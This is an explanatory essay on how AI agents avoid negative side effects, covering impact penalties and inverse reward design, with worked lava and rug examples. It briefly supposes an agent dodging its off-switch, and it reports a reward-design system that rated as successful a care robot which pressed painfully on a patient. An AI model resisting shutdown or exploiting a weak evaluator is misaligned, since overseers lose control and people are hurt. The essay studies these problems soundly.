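# How agents learn to avoid side effects: inferring the intended reward and updating the model

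## What a side effect is and what the agent does not know

A negative side effect is an unwanted effect of an agent's action that the agent's model or objective does not account for. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a cleaning robot, a self-driving car, or a program that edits files on request. An agent can carry out its task exactly as its designers specified and still damage something they never mentioned. Researchers have developed two main ways for the agent to learn what the designers left out. It can infer what they wanted from the evidence it has, or it can correct its model after someone has seen or reported the damage. Much of this research uses simulated robots in small grid worlds. The same concern now applies to agents built on language models, though *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly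 considered side effects in these agents when evaluating them.

### A robot, a box and a rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the example of a household robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as it can, with a rug in the way. The paper models the room as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four main parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that assigns a number to each action in each state. In the simulation, the room is a 15 × 15 grid. A state $\langle x, y, b, c\rangle$ lists the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. Every action takes one unit of time, so the reward is −1 per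 step.

A policy specifies which action the robot takes in each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward on average, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Here the optimal policy is to take the fastest route, so the robot crosses the rug and dirties it.

We can see what went wrong by writing the reward in terms of features, the measured properties of a state or path. A common choice is a weighted sum, $R = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$, where each $\phi$ is a feature and each $w$ sets how much that feature matters. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and drags the box over 4 squares of rug, while a detour takes 14 steps and touches none. The designer gave steps a weight of −1 and did not mention the rug, so its weight is effectively zero. Under this proxy reward, the one the designer wrote down, the direct route scores −10 and the detour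 −14. Suppose also that the owner considers dragging the box over one square of rug as bad as 5 extra steps. Under the true reward, the one that would express everything the owner wants, the direct route scores −30 and the detour's score is unchanged. Any penalty above 1 per square would make the detour score higher.

A better planner would not prevent the side effect, since it would only find the direct route sooner. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) restrict their definition to side effects that would still occur if an oracle gave the agent an optimal policy for its reward. This separates the problem from safe exploration, which deals with accidents that happen while the agent is still learning.

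### The definition, and two distinctions inside it

Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects in terms of trajectories. A trajectory $\zeta$ is a sequence of state-action pairs, $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$, and $N(\zeta,E)$ is the probability that a negative side effect occurs when the agent follows $\zeta$ in environment $E$. A separate function gives the penalty for the effect, which depends on how much the user tolerates. For example, a smear on a rug may be serious in one home but barely matter in another. The agent typically knows neither function at the start.

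A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task with $N(\zeta,E)=0$ on every trajectory the policy can produce, and unavoidable otherwise. Dirtying a rug is avoidable if the robot can go around it on bare floor. If carpet covers the whole floor, the effect is unavoidable, and the robot can only dirty less of the carpet or refuse the job. The definition does not take task performance into account, so the dirt is still avoidable even if the detour takes ten times as long. The user may well prefer some dirt to the wait, so the same researchers let the user set a slack, which is the most task performance the agent may give up to reduce side effects. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) still tests its method on both avoidable and unavoidable side effects.

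Side effects also differ in how much history they depend on. An effect is Markovian if a single action in a single state causes it immediately, as when one push over the rug damages it. Other effects build up over many actions. A sturdy rug may be unmarked after one crossing but have a track worn into it after thirty, and no single push causes that damage. A penalty on individual pushes cannot express this harm unless the state also counts earlier crossings, which makes the effect Markovian again but the state space much larger. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) address the general case by attaching side effects to whole trajectories, whereas earlier work attached them to state-action pairs.

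### Three gaps in what the agent knows

An agent may cause a side effect for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. In a prediction gap, the agent's model does not forecast the effect. In a preference gap, the model forecasts the effect correctly, but the agent has no information that anyone minds. In a representation gap, the agent's state has no variables that could describe the effect or the circumstances that produce it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) illustrates the preference gap with a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall. The robot cannot learn from seeing the scratch that scratches are bad, so it may go on making them.

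The clearest example of a preference gap is a robot that has to move a box and knocks over a vase in its path because going around takes longer. In a typical grid-world version, the state records whether the vase is intact, and the transition function predicts the breakage with certainty. The reward function lacks only a weight on broken vases, so more accurate physics would not prevent the breakage.

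The rug case is less clear-cut. The robot's state, $\langle x,y,b,c\rangle$, has no entry for dirt, so strictly speaking the robot cannot represent the harm. But the state does include whether the robot is pushing and what surface it is on, which together determine when the dirt appears. If the owner objects after a crossing, the robot can associate the objection with "pushing, on rug" and avoid that combination from then on, without any notion of dirt. For practical purposes, this is a prediction gap that feedback can close. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the same point in their survey, where they say that an agent that gets feedback from someone else may only need to observe the conditions that trigger the effect, while an agent that must recognise side effects on its own needs much broader knowledge. The robot would have a representation gap if its state also left out surface type,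 because it could not tell rug from bare floor and so could not generalise from the owner's objections. It could memorise the coordinates where it heard them, but this would work only until somebody moved the rug.

A car that splashes pedestrians can fall into any of the three. The survey describes a self-driving car whose designers tested it carefully for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but which drives fast through puddles to minimise travel time. The survey attributes this to the car's model not accounting for the undesirability of splashing people, which sounds like a preference gap. But a route planner may well not model spray at all, in which case there is also a prediction gap. In the simulated version from the 2022 paper, the state includes the car's speed, whether there is a puddle and whether a pedestrian is nearby. A fast splash carries a penalty of 10 with a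 pedestrian nearby and 5 without, so the car has all the variables it needs to learn the difference. Without the pedestrian variable, the two situations become one state, and the car can at best learn an average penalty. If someone is standing by one puddle in five, that average is 6, which is too low when a pedestrian is nearby and too high when no one is.

So the gap depends on how a particular model is built, and the same accident can call for different repairs in two different cars.

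### Why designers cannot simply write the list

It may not be feasible for a designer to identify and penalise every side effect in the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gave the problem its present form, begins with a negative reward for breaking the vase. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else, so the agent may cause major damage for a tiny gain on the task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an everyday example that no designer would think to list, a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing the room.

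Amodei and colleagues note a resemblance to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. A logical description of an action has to convey both what the action changes and everything it leaves alone. Lindner and colleagues carry this over to rewards by splitting the reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is comparatively easy to write, because the designer built the agent for that task. The environment part has to cover everything that ought to stay as it is. The analogy is a little loose, because the original problem is about representing what will stay the same rather than what should, so a robot that had solved it could still break the vase.

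Lists also go out of date when a product reaches new users. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. According to the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues, this problem emerged only after the machines were used in Asia. Testing for a fixed list has a related weakness. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a game-like environment for measuring side effects, points out that anyone could pass its test by penalising the particular effects it measures. This would prove little, because there tend to be many more side effects than anyone can list.

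Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects look alike across very different tasks, in reply to the view that the list is each designer's responsibility. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning, so a general method might carry over from one task to the other.

### Inferring the reward or updating the model

The first response to an incomplete list is to treat the true reward as unknown and look for evidence about it. The proxy reward is evidence because a designer wrote it with a particular environment in mind, which is the starting point of inverse reward design. The condition of the room is also evidence, since an intact vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been taking care to walk around it. This kind of inference suits the preference gap and can work before anything breaks. But it requires the right features, and if the state has no entry for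 vases, the agent cannot infer a weight for them.

The alternative is to leave the task reward alone and learn from side effects as they are discovered. The agent collects feedback, learns a penalty from it, and plans again with that penalty included. This suits the prediction gap, as in the rug example. It also preserves the part of the model that already works. Redesigning a deployed system's reward can degrade its performance or introduce new risks, so the system needs extensive testing before it goes back into use. However, the agent usually has to cause a side effect before it can learn to avoid it, unless it can gather experience in a simulator or ask in advance. When the gap is one of representation, neither approach helps much until someone enlarges the state.

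*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) suggests that reporting damage can help language-model agents avoid side effects. In its experiment, agents do one another favours that can break an absent team's code. Penalising harmful favours made cooperation safer, but partly because the agents cooperated less. An automatic check that identified which code had broken the tests worked better. With the check, harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 87%.

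### The rival idea: charge for change itself

An impact penalty is an amount subtracted from an agent's reward when it changes the environment, and it is set without learning which changes people mind. The agent maximises $r - \lambda\, d(s_t; s'_t)$, where $r$ is the task reward, $s'_t$ is a baseline such as the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_t$ departs from that baseline, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduced relative reachability, in which $d$ is the average loss in how easily the agent can still reach each possible state: $\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max(\rho(s'_t;s)-\rho(s_t;s),\,0)$, where $\rho(u;s)$ is the reachability of $s$ from $u$. Breaking a vase makes every state that contains the intact vase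 unreachable, so it is penalised far more than sliding a box a short way across an open floor. Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions instead of states and penalises $\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|$, where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect under the $i$-th auxiliary function after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing.

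This approach is appealing because it doesn't require learning anyone's preferences. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary rewards at random, did not assume that the true reward was among them, and found that five were enough in small grid worlds. According to them, destroying things interferes with so many goals at once that even a few random ones will be affected.

The penalty also falls on wanted changes. An omelette requires broken eggs, and Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward being large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking them. Attainable utility preservation deliberately penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would let an agent dodge its off-switch and keep abilities it would otherwise have lost. But this also penalizes useful improvements, and when Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects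 in Complex Environments*, set $\lambda$ high enough, their agent stopped moving altogether. Tuning $\lambda$ does not always help either. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for every kilogram of waste it releases. The controller may then choose a reaction that yields a little toxic waste over one that yields a lot of harmless oxygen. With a high $\lambda$ the plant shuts down, and with a low one it may keep releasing poison, because the penalty depends on the mass of the waste and not on which kind people object to.

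## The stated reward as evidence of the intended one

The controller of that plant could not tell poison from oxygen without evidence of what people want. In inverse reward design (IRD), the agent infers the true reward from the proxy its designer wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where it can. Alice expects the robot to meet lawns and dirt paths and tests it on both, but after deployment it meets lava. She never considered what weight lava should have, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into it.

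Alice's test ground had no lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there as the reward she wrote, and her tests could not have revealed the omission. A robot that knows where she tested can work this out and treat the lava weight as unknown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The robot likewise interprets Alice's reward by considering what other rewards she could have written.

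### How the inference works

The method starts from the designer's task, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto had earlier formalised as the reward design problem. This problem has four parts: the true reward $r^*$; a world model $\tilde M$, which is an MDP without its reward function; the set of proxy rewards the designer could write; and an agent model $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$, which gives the probability that an agent with proxy weights $\tilde w$ takes path $\xi$ through $\tilde M$. The designer must choose a proxy that makes the agent do well by $r^*$. Singh and his colleagues were interested in agents with limited abilities, for which the best proxy can differ from the true objective. In IRD, the designer is the one with limits, and may overlook something or misjudge a weight.

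IRD runs the problem backwards. The agent knows the proxy, the environment it was meant for, the alternatives and the agent model, and it has to infer $r^*$. It assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy the better the resulting behaviour in the training environment scores under the true reward. With rewards that are weighted sums of features, the probability that she chooses $\tilde w$ is

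$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right),$$

where $w^*$ holds the true weights and $\tilde\phi$ holds the average feature counts of the paths that the proxy produces in training, such as 4 cells of dirt and none of grass. The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is what those paths are worth to the designer. The parameter $\beta$ expresses how good the agent takes her to be at this job. At $\beta = 0$ she picks a proxy at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost always picks the best one available.

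Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, the probability of each candidate $w$ after the agent has seen the proxy:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_{w'})\, dw'.$$

$P(w)$ is the prior, and $\phi_{w'}$ denotes the feature counts that another proxy $w'$ would have produced. The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ sums over every proxy the designer might have written, so the fraction compares her choice with the alternatives.

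This formula depends on the numbers Alice typed only through the behaviour they lead to. That seems wise, given how loosely people choose such numbers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 participants tuned a reward function for the same simulated moon landing, and their weights for distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings varied widely.

### The lava example in numbers

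Suppose Alice could write only two proxies. In training, one sends the robot along a path of 4 dirt cells and the other along a path of 2 grass cells, and she chooses the first. The robot considers four candidates for her true reward, gives each the same prior probability, and sets $\beta$ to 1.

| Candidate weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Value of dirt path | Value of grass path | Probability of Alice's choice | Posterior |
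|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, −1, 0 | −0.4 | −2 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| −0.1, −1, −10 | −0.4 | −2 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| −0.1, −1, +10 | −0.4 | −2 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| −1, −0.1, 0 | −4 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For the first candidate, the probability of Alice's choice is $e^{-0.4}/(e^{-0.4}+e^{-2}) = 0.83$. The next two candidates give the same probability because neither path crosses lava. The robot has learned that Alice prefers dirt to grass but has learned nothing about lava. Changing $\beta$ doesn't break the tie among these three candidates. At $\beta = 0.1$, the robot treats Alice's choice as much weaker evidence, and the fourth candidate's posterior probability rises to 0.20, with 0.27 for each of the others. At $\beta = 10$, the fourth candidate's posterior probability is close to zero.

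The average lava weight across this posterior is 0, the same as if the robot had taken the proxy literally. A robot that maximised average reward would therefore still cross the lava. To make the robot act on its uncertainty about the lava, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues paired IRD with planning for the worst plausible reward.

The result changes if the test ground included lava. Suppose it had a shortcut across a single lava cell, and a third proxy would have sent the robot over it. Alice again chose a proxy that sent the robot along the dirt. The candidate reward with lava at −10 then rises to a probability of 0.69. The candidate with lava at 0 gets 0.31, and the one with lava at +10 falls almost to zero.

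A feature can also be present in training without the posterior reflecting how much the user cares about it. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give the example of a program that buys flights for a user who wants cheap ones, but would pay 5 dollars extra to avoid a layover and 3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a penalty on price, sees the program pick a 6-dollar flight with a stop, adds a penalty on stops, and is satisfied when it picks the 7-dollar nonstop flight. She forgets about overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one. On the next set of flights, it buys a cheap overnight ticket. IRD would have learned from her final reward only that the nonstop flight was the best in the first set. Mindermann and colleagues note that a human assistant with the same information could not guess her view of overnight flights either.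 They propose asking her to choose between rewards that lead to different second-best flights.

### Why the normalising constant is hard, and two ways around it

Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ prevents the inference from favouring rewards just because they assign high values to every path. For example, a fifth candidate could give +5 for each dirt cell and +10 for each grass cell. Both of Alice's paths would then be worth 20, so she would have no reason to prefer either. Without the division, this candidate would score $e^{20}$, about 485 million, against 0.67 for the first candidate in the table. Dividing changes these scores to 0.5 and 0.83.

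$\tilde Z(w)$ is a sum of two terms when there are two proxies, but with continuous weights it is an integral over every reward function Alice could have written. For each of these functions, the agent has to solve a planning problem to find out what the robot would have done, and it must compute the constant again for every candidate $w$. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. The paths a proxy produces do not depend on the true reward, so Mindermann and colleagues save some work by planning once for each proxy, storing the paths, and scoring them under every candidate $w$.

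Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, the agent samples $N$ sets of proxy weights, finds the feature counts $\phi_i$ that each produces, and replaces the integral with a sum:

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_w) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_i).$$

The first term covers the case where Alice's proxy is the candidate itself. (The published equation omits the exponential from this term, apparently a misprint.) Including the term helped in practice, probably because the behaviour that suits $w$ best contributes most to the sum, and a random sample can easily miss it.

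The second approximation borrows from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. The agent integrates over paths, where the exact method integrates over proxies:

$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \left(\frac{\exp(w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\int \exp(w^\top \phi(\xi))\, d\xi}\right)^{\beta},$$

multiplied by the prior if that is not uniform. The agent plans with the proxy in the training environment and records the resulting feature counts. It then proceeds as if an expert had given it $\beta$ demonstrations with those counts. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to have seen. In the table above, each path belongs to exactly one proxy and $\beta$ is 1, so this method gives the same posterior as the exact one.

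### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over target, grass, dirt and lava cells. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with IRD robots, which all planned cautiously and each used one of the two approximations. They measured the share of test runs in which each robot entered a lava cell.

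In the easy version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava, and the researchers drew the proxy weights at random. The lava weight made no difference to behaviour in training, so the IRD robot treated it as unreliable and avoided lava. IRD also helped in a variant with two sensors that agreed throughout training but not at lava cells, which one sensor registered as grass and the other as the target. Weights on either sensor would have explained the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

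The researchers acknowledge that it is not very realistic for a robot to have a lava detector before anyone has thought of lava. In the harder version, they removed the indicators, and each terrain type instead produced a 50-number reading drawn from a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance. The intended proxy gave +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the designer could express it in two ways. One was to collect 1,000 readings from the three familiar terrains and fit a linear function from the raw numbers to the rewards. The other was to train a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attach the rewards to the labels.

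With raw readings, IRD did about as well as it had with direct indicators. Many ways of weighting the 50 numbers agree about dirt, grass and target but disagree about lava, much as three candidates in the table differ only about lava. The robot can therefore be uncertain about lava without having a concept of it.

Classifier outputs made the task much harder for every method. The classifier had no label for lava, so it assigned each lava cell one of its three existing labels. On a map with several lava cells, there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as a target, and a robot that took its reward literally would then head for it. IRD did worse because it worked from these labels, which are a non-linear function of the readings. This made it much harder to find a linear reward that reproduced the training behaviour, which IRD had to do while also estimating how uncertain that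 reward was. A designer who reduces the robot's inputs to a few categories may therefore remove the differences that would have made it cautious.

No human designer took part in these experiments, so they show what IRD can do when its account of the designer is roughly right.

### Knowing where and how the designer tested

The inference depends on an accurate record of the training environment. Suppose Alice tested only on dirt and grass, but the robot's records wrongly include the lava shortcut. Her proxy gives lava a weight of 0, so on the recorded map it would have sent the robot across the lava. The robot infers that she watched this happen and approved. If the other proxy would still have led over the grass, the probability of the correct candidate, with lava at −10, falls from 0.33 to about 0.0001, and that of the candidate with lava at +10 rises to 0.41. The robot is then attracted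 to lava, whereas a robot that took the proxy literally would have been indifferent to it.

Real designers seem to write rewards that suit some environments and fail in others. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small grid game. The player should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. When the food and water were in adjacent corners of the grid, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues count this as support for IRD, since it suggests that a written reward is evidence about the goal rather than a full specification of it.

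The participants were supposed to write a reward that worked in every layout, and the game drew a new layout each time they trained a player. An agent that treated the official task as the training environment would assume that they had checked the hard layouts, where their rewards tended to fail. The agent would instead need a log of what each person had actually watched, which is harder to keep.

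The agent model causes a similar problem. IRD calculates what a proxy leads to by assuming near-optimal planning, but designers adjust their rewards to suit the learning algorithm they are using. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. One of them discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with a common deep-learning method and chose one that scored 1,031 with the same method. An agent that reconstructs the designer's observations with the wrong algorithm can get a very different $\tilde\phi$.

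Testing in more environments would leave fewer weights undetermined. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that uses the current posterior to propose environments where the proxy is likely to fail. In its driving simulations, one proposal was a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. A rule of thumb would have rated that road easy, but the self-driving car crashed there.

### Linear rewards and the choice of prior

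IRD can find the true reward only if the prior includes it. If the robot's prior had left out the candidate with lava at −10, the posterior would have split almost evenly between 0 and +10, and even the most cautious planner would have treated lava as harmless at worst. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that such a prior is an algorithmic component that the designer chooses, so anyone who evaluates the agent should evaluate the prior too. Alice's blind spot about lava can return through the prior, because she has to supply a range of plausible lava weights, or a feature space broad enough to contain them, without having thought of lava.

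Restricting the candidates to linear rewards can also exclude the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that perceives terrain as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of those values is unlikely to represent how people value grass and lava, and no amount of evidence about the weights would fix this.

Mindermann and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is wrong by simulating a designer whose true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for interactions between features. An agent that assumed a linear reward became confident in its answer and then performed badly in new environments. This false confidence is worse than uncertainty, because a cautious planner is careful only about what the posterior leaves uncertain. But the true reward and the proxy need not take the same form. An agent that allowed for quadratic rewards could learn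 about them from a designer who chose among simple linear proxies, because the inference uses only the behaviour those proxies produce. In these experiments, the designers were also simulated and made exactly the kind of errors the agent expected.

However rich its prior, an agent can learn only a limited amount from what the designer tells it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer who sends a message of $k$ bits, from which the agent constructs a reward function $\hat r$. They show that $k \ge I(r^*; \hat r)$, where the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits of information that $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward over outcomes would need an impractically large number of bits to be safe. If the proxy and the description of the training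 environment count as the message, the bound also applies to the average reward under an IRD posterior. IRD can identify which weights the message left open, but the agent needs more evidence to determine their values.

### When designers make the same mistake twice

The parameter $\beta$ describes a designer whose errors are random noise. If the agent is wrong only about how noisy she is, the mistake does little harm, because $\beta$ and $w$ appear in the likelihood only as a product. An agent that assumes $\beta = 1$ when the actual value is 2 will infer weights twice as large as they should be, but it will still rank every path correctly as long as its prior allows the larger weights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same observation about people who demonstrate a task.

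Repeated errors are more damaging. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends IRD to a designer who writes a separate proxy for each of several training environments, so she doesn't have to find one that works in all of them. The method assumes that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so the agent can multiply the likelihoods. In the lava example, Alice's choice favours the first candidate over the fourth by about 38 to 1. Three such choices in three similar environments would favour it by about 55,000 to 1. But if she chose the dirt path each time because of a single misunderstanding, the second and third choices add no evidence, and the odds should still be about 38 to 1.

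A reinforcement learning agent adds up reward over time, but Booth and colleagues found that most of their participants misunderstood this. When choosing rewards, 83% considered how good each state was in itself, and only about 30% mentioned accumulation. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. The participant's reward followed this ranking and gave +0.3 for each step spent hungry but not thirsty. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink until the game ends. An agent using IRD would take the reward as evidence that the participant wanted something like this behavior, and a larger $\beta$ would make it more confident in that mistaken conclusion.

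Language models now write many reward functions, and they make different kinds of errors. *RDA* (2026) restates the reward design problem with a written instruction or a video in place of the true reward. The system looks for a reward function whose trained policy best matches that instruction or video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares such systems. In a typical round, the language model proposes several reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each and keeps the function whose policy scores best. In one run on a simulated button-pressing task, the best of eight proposals led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

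This fits IRD's central assumption well, since a proxy survives because of the behaviour it produces in training. The trouble is how the system judges that behaviour. Some systems use a benchmark score, and others use a second model that looks at images of the result. In simulated care tasks, one robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. People would have trouble noticing this too. When two of the researchers rated video clips for whether the robot had completed the task, their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on table-top manipulation but only 0.36 on the care tasks, where success depends partly on forces that a video doesn't show.

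Alice's test ground had no lava, so IRD could remain uncertain about lava. The painful force did occur in training, but nobody was measuring it when the system chose the reward. An agent that assumed the designer had judged the full behaviour would infer that the force was acceptable. IRD therefore needs a record of what the designer could perceive, as well as where the tests took place.

### Preferences or mistakes?

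IRD also assumes that Alice is trying to get what she wants and is better at it than chance. If $\beta$ is −1, she tends to choose the proxy whose behaviour is worse by her own standards. The same choice of the dirt path then makes the fourth candidate the most probable, at 0.66, with 0.11 for each of the others. A designer with weights $w$ and parameter $\beta$ makes every choice with the same probability as one with weights $-w$ and parameter $-\beta$, so no number of proxies could distinguish them.

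Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, even for an observer who has seen the person act in every possible situation. They describe the person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. Every reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns $\pi$.

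The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and they find that some absurd explanations are among the shortest. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In another, the person wants only to perform each action they actually perform. The program for either needs little more than the policy itself. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an explanation in which someone competently pursues their goals is about as simple as one in which they incompetently pursue the opposite.

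Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is informal and includes the number and variety of human biases, disagreements between cultures about what is rational, and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a formula. This argument is weaker, because an explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest that fits. The failure to find a formula also doesn't show that the explanation is complex, since physicists haven't finished writing down the laws of nature either. But the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on this argument, because a preference for short programs cannot decide between two programs of nearly equal length.

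The argument rules out only inference that makes no assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. People constantly judge what others want and where they have made mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A few such assumptions might be enough for a machine. Requiring only that $\beta$ be positive rules out the reversed Alice, and that assumption is easy to defend when five in six of Booth's participants wrote rewards that worked in the simpler layouts.

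*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows that slightly richer assumptions can make it possible to infer a preference that most of a person's choices go against. Its model allows for false beliefs and for temptation, represented as a discount that gives extra weight to immediate rewards. In one example, a simulated person chooses a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts, while the paper's model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café and sometimes gives in on the way there. Human judges reason similarly. When 120 people explained the walks of characters who had earlier favoured the café, they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved yielding to temptation or avoiding it. The inference is not decisive, however, because 0.59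 is only slightly above even odds and depends on how much random error the model assumes.

Some mathematical results show how accurate the assumptions have to be. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far a person may depart from each standard model before it leads to false conclusions about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a more encouraging result. If a reward close to the true one explains a demonstrator's behaviour in every environment, then an agent using the reward it learns will do about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would have. This result covers someone who is slightly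 mistaken about the task, but a missing penalty of 10 on lava is too large a mistake for it to cover.

For larger errors, researchers can add detail to the behavioural model by hand, as Evans and colleagues did, or try to learn the model from data. In a model of people who write reward functions, a natural detail to add would be their habit of scoring states one at a time. An agent that knew about this habit could read the thirsty player's reward as a ranking of four conditions, and would have no reason to think that anyone wanted it to drink for 200 steps.

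## Acting when the reward is uncertain: caution and questions

Alice's robot has inferred a posterior over rewards in which a lava cell could be worth −10, 0 or +10 to her, but it still needs a rule for using those probabilities to choose a route. Suppose it can take a shortcut across 2 cells of dirt and 1 of lava, or a detour across 6 cells of dirt.

| Candidate weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Posterior | Value of shortcut | Value of detour |
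|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, −1, 0 | 0.33 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| −0.1, −1, −10 | 0.33 | −10.2 | −0.6 |
| −0.1, −1, +10 | 0.33 | 9.8 | −0.6 |
| −1, −0.1, 0 | 0.01 | −2 | −6 |
| Average over the posterior | | −0.22 | −0.65 |
| Worst case | | −10.2 | −6 |

The most obvious rule is to take the route with the higher average reward, but that route crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging is the same as planning with the average weights, so it discards the uncertainty that IRD computed.

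### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Their robot draws a set of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and chooses the path that does best under whichever of them is worst for it:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i^\top \phi(\xi).$$

The shortcut's worst value is −10.2 and the detour's is −6, so the robot takes the detour. A second version looks for the worst weights separately at each time step:

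$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_t \min_i\ w_i^\top \phi(s_t).$$

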